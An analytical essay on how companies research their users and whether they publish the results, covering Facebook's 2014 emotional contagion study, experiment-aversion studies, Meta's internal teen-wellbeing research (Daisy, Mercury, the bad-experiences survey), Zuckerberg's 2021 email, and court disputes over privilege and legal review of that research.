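A company attracts little scrutiny when it experiments on users to make more money, but a great deal when it studies a general question and publishes the results. *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, called the resulting disincentives "weird". It argued that the risks to users are probably greater in the commercial case, and that society benefits less because the company keeps the findings to itself.

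That July the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several co-authors warned in *Nature* that misjudgements about the study would drive social trials underground. The sociologist Matthew Salganik later wrote only that the criticism "may have" had this effect, in the *Emotional Contagion* section of his textbook *Bit by Bit*. He attributed to others the view that companies still run these experiments but no longer discuss them in public.

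Uri Simonsohn, a behavioural scientist, said in an interview published as Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* that several companies, which he did not name, decided to stop working with academics on experiments after the backlash.

These few accounts are testimony, and none includes a count of the experiments that companies published before and after 2014. Such a count would help, but it could not show whether companies were running fewer experiments or hiding more of them. Facebook employees also published a description of the company's new ethics review in 2016, which is some evidence of greater openness. It is plausible that companies learned to keep quiet, and doing so fits their incentives, but nobody has shown how often it happened.

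### Do people object to experiments, or to what is in them?

If the public dislikes experiments in themselves, a company will damage its reputation by publishing even a harmless one. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found evidence of this dislike. In its first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections. Some read that he had a safety checklist printed on every doctor's badge, some that he had it put up on posters, and some that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to learn which worked better. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but the experiment scored only 2.74.

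The team ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants, on subjects from retirement plans to self-driving cars, and the pattern appeared in most of them. In the four experiments where they analysed people's reasons, 18% of those who read about a randomised test complained that nobody had been asked or told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy did, although nobody in those stories had consented either. The team also had in mind a real case, in which the education company Pearson was criticised for randomly showing encouraging messages to some students who used its software. Nobody had complained about the earlier version, which had no encouraging messages.

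*Critical Condition* (Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2020) reports six studies of corporate experiments that support the opposite conclusion. People accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception and no one had consented. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they rejected the experiment too, though less strongly than they rejected the policy alone. Simonsohn gives the example of a company that wants its employees to go to the gym. People would accept an experiment that tests a €5 reward for going but object to one that tests a fine for staying away, because they hate the fine itself.

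The same three researchers argued in *Experimentation Aversion* (2019) that Meyer and colleagues had made the wrong comparison. In their example, 30% of people cannot tolerate dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts. A dessert containing either ingredient is objectionable to 30%, but a random choice between the two desserts is objectionable to 60%, even if none of them object to randomness itself. They argued that the right test compares each person's view of the experiment with that person's view of the worse option. Meyer's participants had rated only one option each, so the critics had to estimate this by pairing answers from different people. The aversion disappeared in the seven scenarios they reanalysed, where the experiments scored 3.48 on average and the worse options 3.44.

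Meyer's group then collected the missing data. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than the policy each person liked less. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options, so opinion was more divided than hostile.

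Later researchers have disagreed about experiment aversion. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, a team at Aarhus and Boston universities ran seven studies in medical settings and found the aversion only in the one that copied the original exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the other six had changed so many details at once that nobody could tell which change mattered.

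People may also be more tolerant of experiments in practice than their moral judgments suggest. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, described a German programme that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. Only 39% of participants thought a randomised test of two ways to promote it was the most morally appropriate choice. In another group, whose choice could determine what happened to 200 households, 72% chose the test. Unlike Facebook's users, though, these participants were deciding on an experiment on other people, and some stood to earn money from its results.

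The critics' statistical point was correct, but Heck and colleagues' better data show that some people do dislike an experiment even when they accept each of its parts. How many people react this way depends heavily on the scenario. None of the scenarios in the studies by Meyer's group involved a social network or a chatbot, and giving a low rating in an online survey has no consequences for the participant.

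The comments that Hallinan and colleagues collected partly support both sides. Some people objected to any experiment and compared themselves to lab rats. Others were upset mainly about the group with the gloomier feed, as Mislavsky and colleagues would predict. Many were dismayed to learn that an algorithm selected which of their friends' posts they saw, an objection to the everyday product that no change to the experiment could have addressed.

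### What a company would do with each answer

If Mislavsky and colleagues are right, a company can safely publish its experiments as long as users would accept each version tested on its own, and it can check this by surveying them beforehand. On this view, Facebook went wrong by making some people's feeds gloomier. The much larger experiment on links drew little reaction, which fits this explanation, although one comparison cannot prove it.

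The advice is less useful to a company that wants to know whether its product does harm. Suppose it compares people who have a certain chatbot feature with people who don't. Both versions look acceptable when the study begins. If the study finds that the feature makes people lonelier, the version with the feature becomes unacceptable, and everyone outside the study has been using it all along. Careful design can prevent a scandal about the company's methods, but it can't prevent anger about the findings.

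If Meyer and colleagues are right, even a harmless experiment can damage a company's reputation once people hear about it. The safest way for the company to protect its reputation is then to change the product for everybody without testing the change, or to test it and say nothing. Meyer and colleagues warned of both. A better explanation might not help either, since participants who were told that the hospital would adopt whichever method saved more lives were hardly more favourable than those who were not.

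Meyer and colleagues consider it inconsistent to demand consent for a test but not for an untested policy. That argument is strong when the company might sensibly have adopted either version anyway. It is weaker for Facebook, since nobody had proposed a feed with fewer cheerful posts as an improvement. Meyer and colleagues accept that people can reasonably insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy on them.

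Asking for consent would address much of the criticism of Facebook, but it would also tell thousands of people that a study exists. As in Dye's model, that makes a bad result harder to hide, because participants and journalists can ask what the company found. A company that intends to publish whatever it learns loses little by asking for consent, but one that wants to see the result before deciding whether to publish has a reason to run an ordinary product test instead, which it need not announce.

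## Meta's internal studies of teenagers, and what the 2021 leak changed

Facebook used to publish research on teenagers. From 2011 to 2015, it worked with psychologists at Yale University on the form that 13- and 14-year-olds used to complain about a post, and it released slides of the results. Teenagers had told the researchers that the word "report" suggested authority and trouble, so the new form began with "This post is a problem" and later asked how the post made them feel. With an early version, 43% of those who completed a more serious complaint turned to a trusted adult, compared with 19% under the old form. Facebook then randomly assigned users to the old form or a newer one, and 402,269 young teenagers filed complaints in the last four months of 2012. Arturo Bejar, the engineering director who led Facebook's work on user safety, later included the slides in *Internal Instagram and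 Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023), which he gave to the US Senate.

Facebook could easily be open about this subject because other teenagers had written the hurtful posts and the company was supplying the remedy. Within a few years, its researchers were asking whether Instagram, which it also owns, made teenagers feel worse, and the company kept most of their findings to itself.

Meta's internal studies of teenagers became public in September 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving the company. Haugen also gave the documents to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard discussion paper, counted 19 internal studies of teenagers' health in the documents,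 with 70 separate recommendations.

### The body-image slides

The *Journal* published its best-known article on 14 September. It was the paper's second major story about Facebook in two days, after one on a programme that let celebrities and politicians break Facebook's rules (Dugan, 2021, *What Facebook is hiding from us*). In the research behind the second story, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their bodies. An internal slide shortened this to the claim that Instagram worsened body-image problems for "one in three teen girls".

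The short version omits that the 32% applies only to girls who feel bad about their bodies. If 400 in every 1,000 girls feel that way and Instagram makes 32% of them feel worse, that is 128 girls, or about one in eight of the whole group.

Meta made this objection in a public reply later that month. It said that the question covered only girls who already had body-image problems, and that some of the research in the article involved only 40 teenagers. It added that the survey had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that on all of them except body image, girls who had the problem more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt.

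The criticisms of the headline are fair. The defence based on the other 11 problems is weaker, because it relies on the same kind of evidence, which cannot establish a benefit if it cannot establish a harm. A girl who says Instagram eased her loneliness is guessing how she would have felt without it, just like a girl who says it made her hate her body.

Meta had studied an awkward question about teenagers but had not published the research. The internal write-up was blunter than a public statement would have been, and enough employees could open the file that Haugen, who worked on other matters, was able to copy it.

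### Project Daisy

Some of the research on teenagers led to proposals for changing the product. One of these, Project Daisy, was tested in a large trial. It hid like counts on other people's posts but not on users' own. The company announced it in November 2019 as a way to reduce anxiety about likes. Internal documents quoted in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* gave a second aim, to signal that the company "cares about wellbeing" and improve its reputation.

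One participant liked that "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped". Others missed the counts, which they had used to judge whether a post was worth their time. The table gives average answers, on a scale from one to five, from about 5,500 younger Instagram users in the seventh week.

| Question | Like counts visible | Like counts hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
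| How much did you care about the likes your posts received? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| Would hiding others' counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |

Young users compared themselves with others a little less, cared a little less about likes, and tended to think the change was good for them, but they didn't feel any better when they looked at their feeds. The differences in comparing and caring are one or two tenths of a point, and being in the Daisy group accounts for only about half of 1% of the variation in either answer. These effects are still about seven times larger than the largest emotional effects in Facebook's 2014 paper. However, the Harvard paper's summary reports that Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' wellbeing, which overstates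 the results in its tables.

The cost was also uncertain. Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, so the true loss may have been anywhere from 0.1% to 1.9%. Users gave 1.2% fewer likes and wrote 2.1% fewer comments.

In March 2020, the company's researchers tentatively recommended launching Daisy, a feature that hid likes, on Instagram. They acknowledged that their findings did not strongly support a launch and called the decision "a judgment call". One argument in favour was the "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics". A later document set out two options, to launch with adjustments and more research, or to block the launch because Daisy had missed its commercial targets. Instagram did not release the feature until May 2021, and left it off by default. Its public explanation, that hiding likes had helped some people and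 annoyed others, was true but did not mention revenue.

Fear for its reputation usually gives a company a reason to do less research or say less about it. With Daisy, the hope of a better reputation counted in favor of changing the product, even though the measured benefit was slight. A company that wants credit for caring about teenagers will prefer a change that journalists can see on the screen, which may not be the change that helps teenagers most.

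*Case Study on Online Youth Harms* criticises the company for dropping Daisy on Facebook, arguing that the results for teenagers there were comparable. The survey figures in its appendix don't support this. Young Facebook users who had tried the hidden counts rated the idea 2.94 for themselves, below the 3.20 from those who had not. The trial covered only Australia and the paper gives no margin of error, but these scores give little reason to think that Facebook dropped something its teenagers wanted.

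The paper's argument about the default setting is stronger. Few people change a setting they have never noticed, so an optional feature reaches mostly those who already know they have a problem. The same issue arose at a trial in Oakland in August 2026, in which four states accused Meta of designing its products to addict children. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature*, reported the testimony of George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on Instagram's wellbeing team. The team had wanted to turn on a prompt to "take a break" automatically for younger teenagers, but Volichenko said it did not get approval because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable". Those metrics measured how long and how often people used the product. Meta made the prompt the default for teenagers after it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024.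 At the trial, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected to judging the company by one feature among many.

Daisy stopped at the last of the six decisions, whether to change the product. A 2019 proposal to disable beauty filters apparently stopped there too. According to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, which relied on press coverage of court documents, Mark Zuckerberg rejected the proposal despite support from several senior executives and outside advisers.

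### Project Mercury

Hiding like counts tests the effect of one feature. To learn whether a whole product affects people, a company can run a deactivation study, in which randomly chosen users stop using the product and researchers compare them with those who continue. Meta began one, called Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen.

Most of what outsiders know about Mercury comes from lawsuits by US school districts. *Mountains of Evidence*, published in After Babel, a newsletter by the New York University psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, dates the project to 2019 and describes a plan for users to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month. The American Bazaar dates it to 2020. Both quote the same finding from the pilot, a small trial before the full study, that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.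 Meta then halted the project.

The two sides disagree about what the pilot showed. A Meta researcher wrote at the time that "the Nielsen study does show causal impact on social comparison", and staff had described its design as much better than those in the existing literature. Meta maintains that the pilot did not rule out the effect of participants' expectations. People who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up, and the improvement may have been due more to that belief than to Facebook's effects.

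This is a serious objection. A drug trial can hide who is receiving the treatment by giving the comparison group a dummy pill, but people who give up Facebook know they have done so. Outside researchers have the same difficulty. After Babel cites an average improvement of about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect, across experiments in which people cut down on social media, but those participants also knew what they were giving up. Altering people's feeds without telling them is one way to avoid the problem, but Facebook drew heavy criticism for doing that in 2014.

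Still, participants' expectations are a reason to improve a study, and pilot studies are meant to find such faults. Meta could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no benefit also improved. It could also have had a third group give up a different app with a bad reputation. Neither step would have settled the question completely, but Meta had enough staff and users to try both.

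Meta has not made the pilot's sample size public, and outsiders don't know how large the improvements were, so they can't tell whether the result was larger than chance would produce, whatever the staff wrote about it. A randomised design can show a causal effect, but a small trial may still measure that effect inaccurately.

The plaintiffs say that Meta shut the research down because it had found harm. Managers may also have sincerely thought the pilot was poor and not much wanted to pay for a better one. Which explanation is true matters more for judging Meta's honesty than for judging what it knew. Under either account, the company had a way to find out whether its main product made people unhappy, disliked the first result, and did not run the full study. Of the four studies described here, only Mercury ended at the stage of deciding whether to investigate.

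Meta's doubts about self-reported feelings are also less persuasive because it applied them unevenly. In its 2021 reply to the *Journal*, Meta used girls' own reports as evidence that Instagram helped them.

### A survey of bad experiences

Bejar left Facebook in 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant on Instagram's wellbeing team. By then the company judged its safety work largely by prevalence, its term for how often people saw content that broke its rules. (This is different from a prevalence estimate of how many users show signs of a problem.) Bejar thought the company's measure missed most of what upset people. A stranger had told his 16-year-old daughter to get back to the kitchen after she posted a video about cars, and the measure did not count the comment because it broke no rule.

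His team developed the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, or BEEF, and used it to survey 237,923 people in the summer of 2021. Instagram (2024) described the design and results in an internal presentation that later became a court exhibit. Each person answered questions about five kinds of experience, chosen at random from 22. Those who had experienced any of the five in the past week then answered further questions, such as where on Instagram it had happened and what they had done about it.

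In all, 51.6% reported at least one bad experience in the previous seven days. The rates for individual experiences are more useful than this total. The 22 experiences ranged from unwanted sexual advances and threats of self-harm to seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so the total is not the share of users who suffered harm. It also leaves out anyone whose only bad experience was among the 17 they weren't asked about.

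Younger people were generally more likely to report bad experiences. Among those aged 13 to 15, 54.1% reported at least one, compared with 31.2% of those aged 45 or over, and this youngest group had the highest rate for eight of the 22 experiences. Strangers made 93.8% of the unwanted sexual advances, and recipients most often said they came in a private message. However, the age question came last in the survey, and only 67.5% of respondents reached it. If people with more bad experiences were more willing to finish, the figures by age would be too high.

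The survey was also part of an experiment, which has attracted much less attention. Instagram had kept a group of users on a version without the changes that its wellbeing and related teams made in the first half of 2021. This group answered some of the same questions, in a sample large enough to detect differences of one percentage point. The changes had reduced reports of disturbing images and of trouble posting, and had slightly increased worries about privacy, which were the only statistically significant differences in the presentation. For the other problems the teams had worked on, the survey found no clear sign that users had noticed an improvement.

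On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Bejar emailed some of the results to Zuckerberg and other executives. He estimated that people reported only 1% of their bad experiences and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of the reported cases, or about one in 5,000 of all bad experiences. He also wrote that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week.

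That last figure was wrong, as Bejar explains in his notes for the Senate. Company researchers had given him percentages of the teenagers who had had some bad experience, rather than of all teenagers. Multiplying 24.4% by 54.1%, the share who had had such an experience, gives a rough corrected rate of 13%. The same correction lowers the share who had been bullied from 21.8% to about 12%. One young teenager in eight receiving an unwanted advance every week is still alarming, but anyone quoting the email without the notes would nearly double the rate. Bejar was an honest critic inside the company and had the data in front of him, yet he still made this mistake, which helps to explain why researchers worry that outsiders will misread leaked slides.

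BEEF's fate is disputed. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that it "hit a wall" among managers who had built their careers on reducing prevalence. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said it was absurd to suggest that the two measures conflicted and that work on both continued. Bejar's notes fall between these accounts. Instagram did not adopt all his team's proposals for regularly measuring bad experiences and setting goals to reduce them, but it did give the team more resources.

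The survey was badly timed, as analysis began on 7 September 2021, a week before the *Journal*'s article on teenage girls. The researcher planned to present the findings to Instagram's teams in small meetings in October and to launch a second survey in December. But by October the company was deciding who should be allowed to see research of this kind.

Meta did not publish the results. In a March 2025 deposition about a 2021 survey, probably BEEF, Mosseri said that the company does not generally share survey results and called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" (Claims Journal, *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude*, 2026). He has a point about self-reports, but they are hard to replace here because only the recipient can say whether a message was unwelcome.

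### Thirty-one studies and the ones nobody has seen

Haidt and his colleagues have used the public record to catalogue 31 studies that Meta carried out between 2018 and 2024. The catalogue is useful because descriptions of the studies had been scattered across legal briefs that often run to hundreds of pages. In After Babel, they argue that the studies, taken with academic research, show that social media is not safe for adolescents, and that the agreement between Meta's findings and those of outside researchers should increase confidence in both.

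The agreement is less impressive than it looks because whistleblowers leaked some of the studies in the catalogue and plaintiffs obtained others through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Whistleblowers copy what seems alarming and plaintiffs' lawyers quote what helps their case, so neither has much reason to publicise a study that found nothing. Nobody outside Meta knows how many studies of this kind it ran in those years. If it ran 40, the 31 in the catalogue are most of the evidence, but if it ran 400, they could be the most alarming of a collection that mostly found little.

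Selection also happens within each study. When a study is known only through a legal brief, readers see only the sentences a lawyer chose. Donated chat logs are similarly selective evidence about chatbots.

The people who compiled the catalogue have also taken a side. They present their companion review of academic research as a mock court case against social media, and they support raising the minimum age for accounts to 16. Their summaries may still be accurate, but others might look harder for studies that favour Meta. Other academics disagree with them about the science. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, which is not sympathetic to Meta, cites work by several university groups that found little evidence of a link between social media and poor mental health.

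Selection is less of a problem for claims about what the company knew. BEEF surveyed a random sample of users, so its results would be the same even if Meta had a thousand other unreleased studies. The fuller documents also contain results that suit the company, such as Daisy's failure to improve how people felt. The catalogue is therefore fairly strong evidence that Meta's own researchers repeatedly told it about possible harm to teenagers, but much weaker evidence of how much harm there was on balance.

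On a call with investors in October 2021, Zuckerberg described the coverage as a "coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents" to give a false picture of the company (Fortune, 2021). Meta could address this concern better than anyone by releasing a complete list of its studies.

### The email of 15 September 2021

The day after the *Journal*'s article on teenage girls, Zuckerberg privately emailed senior executives that recent events had made him wonder whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. The recipients included Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, and Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs. The subject line marked the email as privileged, but New Mexico's attorney general obtained it for a lawsuit against Meta, and it became public in early 2026. The fullest account is The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social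 issues* (2026).

He began with Apple, which as far as he knew did not study such questions. He believed it had no content moderators and no way to report a message in iMessage. By treating what people did on its services as their own responsibility, Apple had avoided creating a staff or studies to examine the drawbacks. He said this approach had "worked surprisingly well for them".

Meta, by contrast, reported more child sexual abuse material than other companies and got more criticism for it. He wrote that reporting it "makes it seem like there's more of that behavior on our platforms". In his view, YouTube, Twitter and Snap were doing the same as Apple, but to a lesser degree. YouTube seemed to "intentionally bury its head in the sand", while Twitter and Snap might simply lack the money for research.

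He thought Meta deserved praise for studying these problems. Instead, journalists used its research to argue that it wasn't doing enough, even though some of the recommended fixes were unreasonable because everything has tradeoffs. Leaks made the work harder, and he suggested this might be why the rest of the industry had chosen differently.

The email is the clearest documented case of a chief executive describing the comparison penalty. It shows that Zuckerberg believed in the penalty, and his belief is what matters for predicting what Meta would do. It is weaker evidence that the penalty was as large as he thought.

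Apple is a poor comparison in one respect. People use iMessage mostly for private conversation, whereas Instagram chooses what to show them, so critics had more reason to ask how Instagram's choices affected users. Zuckerberg also noted that Apple had been "roundly criticized" when it tried to act against child abuse material, probably referring to its 2021 plan to scan photos in users' iCloud accounts. But critics of that plan feared surveillance; they were not blaming Apple for the abuse. YouTube is a closer rival, and Zuckerberg was guessing at its motives. YouTube has since pointed to a committee of independent experts who advise it on teenagers, though an advisory committee is no substitute for studies like Mercury or BEEF. Snap began publishing a wellbeing index in 2022.

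Zuckerberg's complaint about abuse reports is the strongest part of his case. A high number of reports can mean that a service has more abuse, more users or better detection, and readers can rarely tell which from a headline. In the economic theory of disclosure, silent companies suffer because buyers suspect the worst of them, but by Zuckerberg's account the public had not become suspicious of them.

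The technology site 9to5Mac summarised the email as a suggestion that Meta do less research, with Apple "bizarrely" held up as a model. This reading is natural but goes a little beyond the passages The Verge quotes. Zuckerberg asked whether to change the approach, argued against it at length, and said that Meta should get credit for the work, but he did not order anyone to stop.

### What his executives replied

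At least two executives argued for continuing the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, wrote that "leaks suck, and will continue to happen" unless the company could find a way to eradicate them, but he thought trying to understand these issues was "the responsible thing to do". He suggested limiting the research to problems that clearly correlated with use of the company's products.

That limit is awkward in practice, though it sounds sensible because Meta can't study every problem its users have. Someone has to do research to find out whether a correlation exists, so the rule would let the company keep studying harms it already suspected but discourage anyone from looking for new ones.

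David Ginsberg, another vice-president, largely agreed with Olivan after several days of "wrestling" with the question. He also argued on commercial grounds that the company needed the research to build a good product, whatever its goals for society. The simple disclosure models leave out this benefit.

A few days later Guy Rosen, who led the company's work on harmful content, set out a range of options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The mildest was to centralise the teams that studied the most sensitive subjects, which would make it easier to control who saw their work. The most drastic was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when Meta needed a study. Rosen described the list as a preliminary exercise. The executives recommended centralising the teams.

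The plan was to announce the reorganisation shortly after Mosseri testified to Congress. Mosseri objected that the news would leak and make it "look like I was hiding something", and Meta announced it before his testimony.

So within the same few weeks, fear of leaks led Meta both to restrict access to its research and to be more open about having done so. Meta could make a study less likely to leak by showing it to fewer people, but a reorganisation affecting whole teams was bound to become known, so the company gained by announcing it first.

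### After the leak

The public now knows far more about what Meta learned. Before September 2021, outsiders had only the company's announcements and a few remarks from former employees. Haugen's documents added 19 studies, which Harvard has put into a searchable archive, and the lawsuits that followed have revealed more.

Access inside the company became tighter, at least by design, since this was the stated advantage of centralising. It is harder to establish how much daily work changed. Volichenko, who was on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, testified that he had heard at work that the team existed mainly to protect Meta in coming lawsuits, and that everything he saw was consistent with this. He said the team had little freedom to act. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in writing that Meta's claim that its lawyers interfered little with research did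 not match experience inside the company. Both are former employees with grievances, although Volichenko was under oath, and neither could see the whole organisation.

Restrictions that keep a study from another leaker like Haugen can also keep it from employees who need its findings. BEEF's author had planned to visit the teams responsible for each problem and show them the findings relevant to their work. The designers of Instagram's private messages, for example, needed to know how many unwanted advances users received there.

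Meta continued to study teenagers after the leak. Haidt's catalogue includes studies up to 2024, and Meta says that it still researches teenagers' wellbeing. Nobody outside the company can say whether it does as much of this research as before, or asks questions as direct as those in Mercury. Bejar understood that in 2023, which Meta called its year of efficiency, the company had cut about half of the Facebook research team that did this kind of work. But Meta was laying off staff throughout the business that year, so even if he is right about the number, the leak may have had little to do with the cut.

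## How research becomes evidence in court, and what lawyers do to it

A plaintiff who sues a company can demand every relevant document it holds, including files that a whistleblower could not access, and a judge can penalise the company for refusing. Any company that studies its users therefore has to consider how the study would look to a jury.

### From study to exhibit

During discovery, the plaintiffs ask for documents on a subject, such as teenagers' sleep, and the company's lawyers search for them. The lawyers may withhold confidential legal advice under attorney–client privilege, but they have to list what they withhold in a privilege log, and the plaintiffs can challenge those decisions. The plaintiffs' lawyers then question the researchers under oath and choose which pages to show the jury.

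Attorney-client privilege protects what clients and lawyers say to each other, not the facts they discuss, so a company cannot make a finished survey confidential by sending a copy to its lawyers. Once the company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, it also has to keep relevant documents. Destroying them is spoliation, which courts can punish.

Plaintiffs can use a study to show that a product caused harm, but many studies are more useful for showing what the company knew. A study too weak to prove cause can still prove knowledge if it reached someone in charge. The pilot for Project Mercury may have been too small to show that Facebook makes people unhappy, but a plaintiff can still ask why managers who read it did not run the full study. In lawsuits about deception, plaintiffs can also use research that contradicts what the company told the public.

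A company's honest doubts about a weak study therefore give it little legal protection. Plaintiffs can present a study that found harm as a warning that managers ignored, while a study that found no harm is a poor defence because plaintiffs will point out its weaknesses. A cautious lawyer might reasonably prefer no study to a weak one. But early studies of a new product are nearly always weak, so a company that followed this preference would seldom start studying its products' effects.

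Recent cases against Meta depended heavily on its internal documents. Daily Journal's *Meta loses bid to exclude internal evidence before August trial* (2026) reported that the judge in the states' case intended to let them use such documents at trial. According to *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, the states' claims relied heavily on research and messages obtained through discovery.

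Companies are strongly tempted to claim privilege too often. A federal judge in California ordered Meta to reconsider its privilege claims over 300 documents, according to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the abbreviation lawyers use in privilege logs. *Meta To Face Sanctions Bid Over Addiction MDL Privilege Log* (Atkins, 2026) reported that plaintiffs said in March 2026 they would seek penalties because Meta had dropped its claims over more than 73,000 documents months after the deadline for gathering evidence. A company with that many documents will mislabel some by accident, and the hats were presumably a joke. Still, plaintiffs can do less with a document that arrives after they have finished questioning witnesses.

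### What legal review does to a study

Because a company cannot hide or discard a finished study, its lawyers have the most freedom before the data exist. Sattizahn described legal review at this stage in his written answers to the Senate. He had worked at Meta for more than six years, partly on virtual reality, and was one of six current and former researchers who gave Congress sworn statements.

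He wrote that lawyers reviewed research at every stage when it covered subjects Meta classed as sensitive, including harm to children and emotional damage. They told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data. Other studies had to change to collect less incriminating information. Lawyers ruled out certain analyses because the results might make Meta's products look harmful, and they directed how researchers worded reports and who inside the company could receive them. He wrote that lawyers edited the results in almost every report he produced after Haugen's disclosures.

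One of his studies found that experiences in Meta's virtual reality led to emotional and psychological harm, particularly among women. By his account, a company lawyer then told him to remove every existing survey question about emotion or psychological wellbeing. When he objected that this would leave Meta less able to prevent the harm, he said, the lawyer answered, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

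If that is accurate, Meta could have kept running its surveys and listed as many research projects as before, while no longer asking the questions whose answers could hurt it.

Another dispute concerned data that researchers had already collected. A mother had discussed sexual harm to a child under 13 in an interview, and Sattizahn says that Meta erased the record because it was "too risky". A Meta spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from young children without a parent's verifiable consent. Sattizahn replied that the rules did not apply, because nobody had questioned the child or recorded identifying details, and that the mother had consented anyway. Privacy law gives lawyers a defensible reason to delete the kind of record that would be most damaging in court, so the deletion alone is weak evidence of motive.

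When researchers objected, he wrote, lawyers told them that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves. One lawyer told him that he might otherwise have to answer publicly for the product's failings. He took this as a threat, though it was also a fair description of what happens to researchers in litigation.

Meta denied that lawyers could approve or reject research projects, and said they never edit results. Lever called the allegations "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". Andy Stone, another spokesman, said the company had approved almost 180 studies on safety and wellbeing in virtual reality since 2022.

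Sattizahn agreed that Meta did such research, and said that the six researchers had carried out many of the studies in Stone's count. They complained that lawyers kept material out of the studies, and the number of studies can't show whether that is true. Comparing drafts from before and after legal review would be far more informative, and courts have now ordered Meta to hand over some such drafts.

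### Four documents, three courts

The order arose from a dispute over four documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers between November 2022 and July 2023. The District of Columbia had sued Meta under its consumer-protection law and received the documents in discovery. Meta demanded them back, claiming privilege.

The District relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which a client loses the privilege by seeking legal advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia agreed that the exception applied. She wrote in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research in order to limit Meta's liability. Related lawsuits were already under way in California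 at the time.

Williams found only probable cause, a fairly low standard, and expressly left open whether Meta had acted on the advice. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) reports that Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings.

In October 2021 Meta's head of global affairs denied in an interview that the company commissioned research and then buried results it disliked. The District argued that Meta could not say this in public while hiding contrary evidence behind privilege. Williams rejected this argument because the statement had not revealed any legal advice and Meta had not made it to gain an advantage in court.

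In January 2026 a federal judge in California considered the same four documents and declined to apply the crime-fraud exception (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In June a federal magistrate judge rejected the states' attempt to use the exception, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) quotes the federal court's reasoning at length. The two courts described the documents quite differently.

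| Document | D.C. Superior Court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Lawyers advised removing parts of research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them | Researchers discussed possible changes to the proposal for a study called MYST, but did not make them in the end |
| 3 | Lawyers tried to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the lawsuits | Researchers discussed redesigning MYST with lawyers; earlier versions still exist |
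| 4 | Lawyers advised on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content | Lawyers suggested changes to slides, which did change over time; earlier versions still exist |

Much of the disagreement is about law. Williams applied the exception to any misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system", and thought that obscuring Meta's liability qualified. The federal court asked whether the lawyers' advice had led to the destruction of evidence, and concluded that it had not because Meta still had the versions from before the advice. The court ordered Meta to produce those versions so that plaintiffs could see what had changed, and warned that its ruling depended on their existence.

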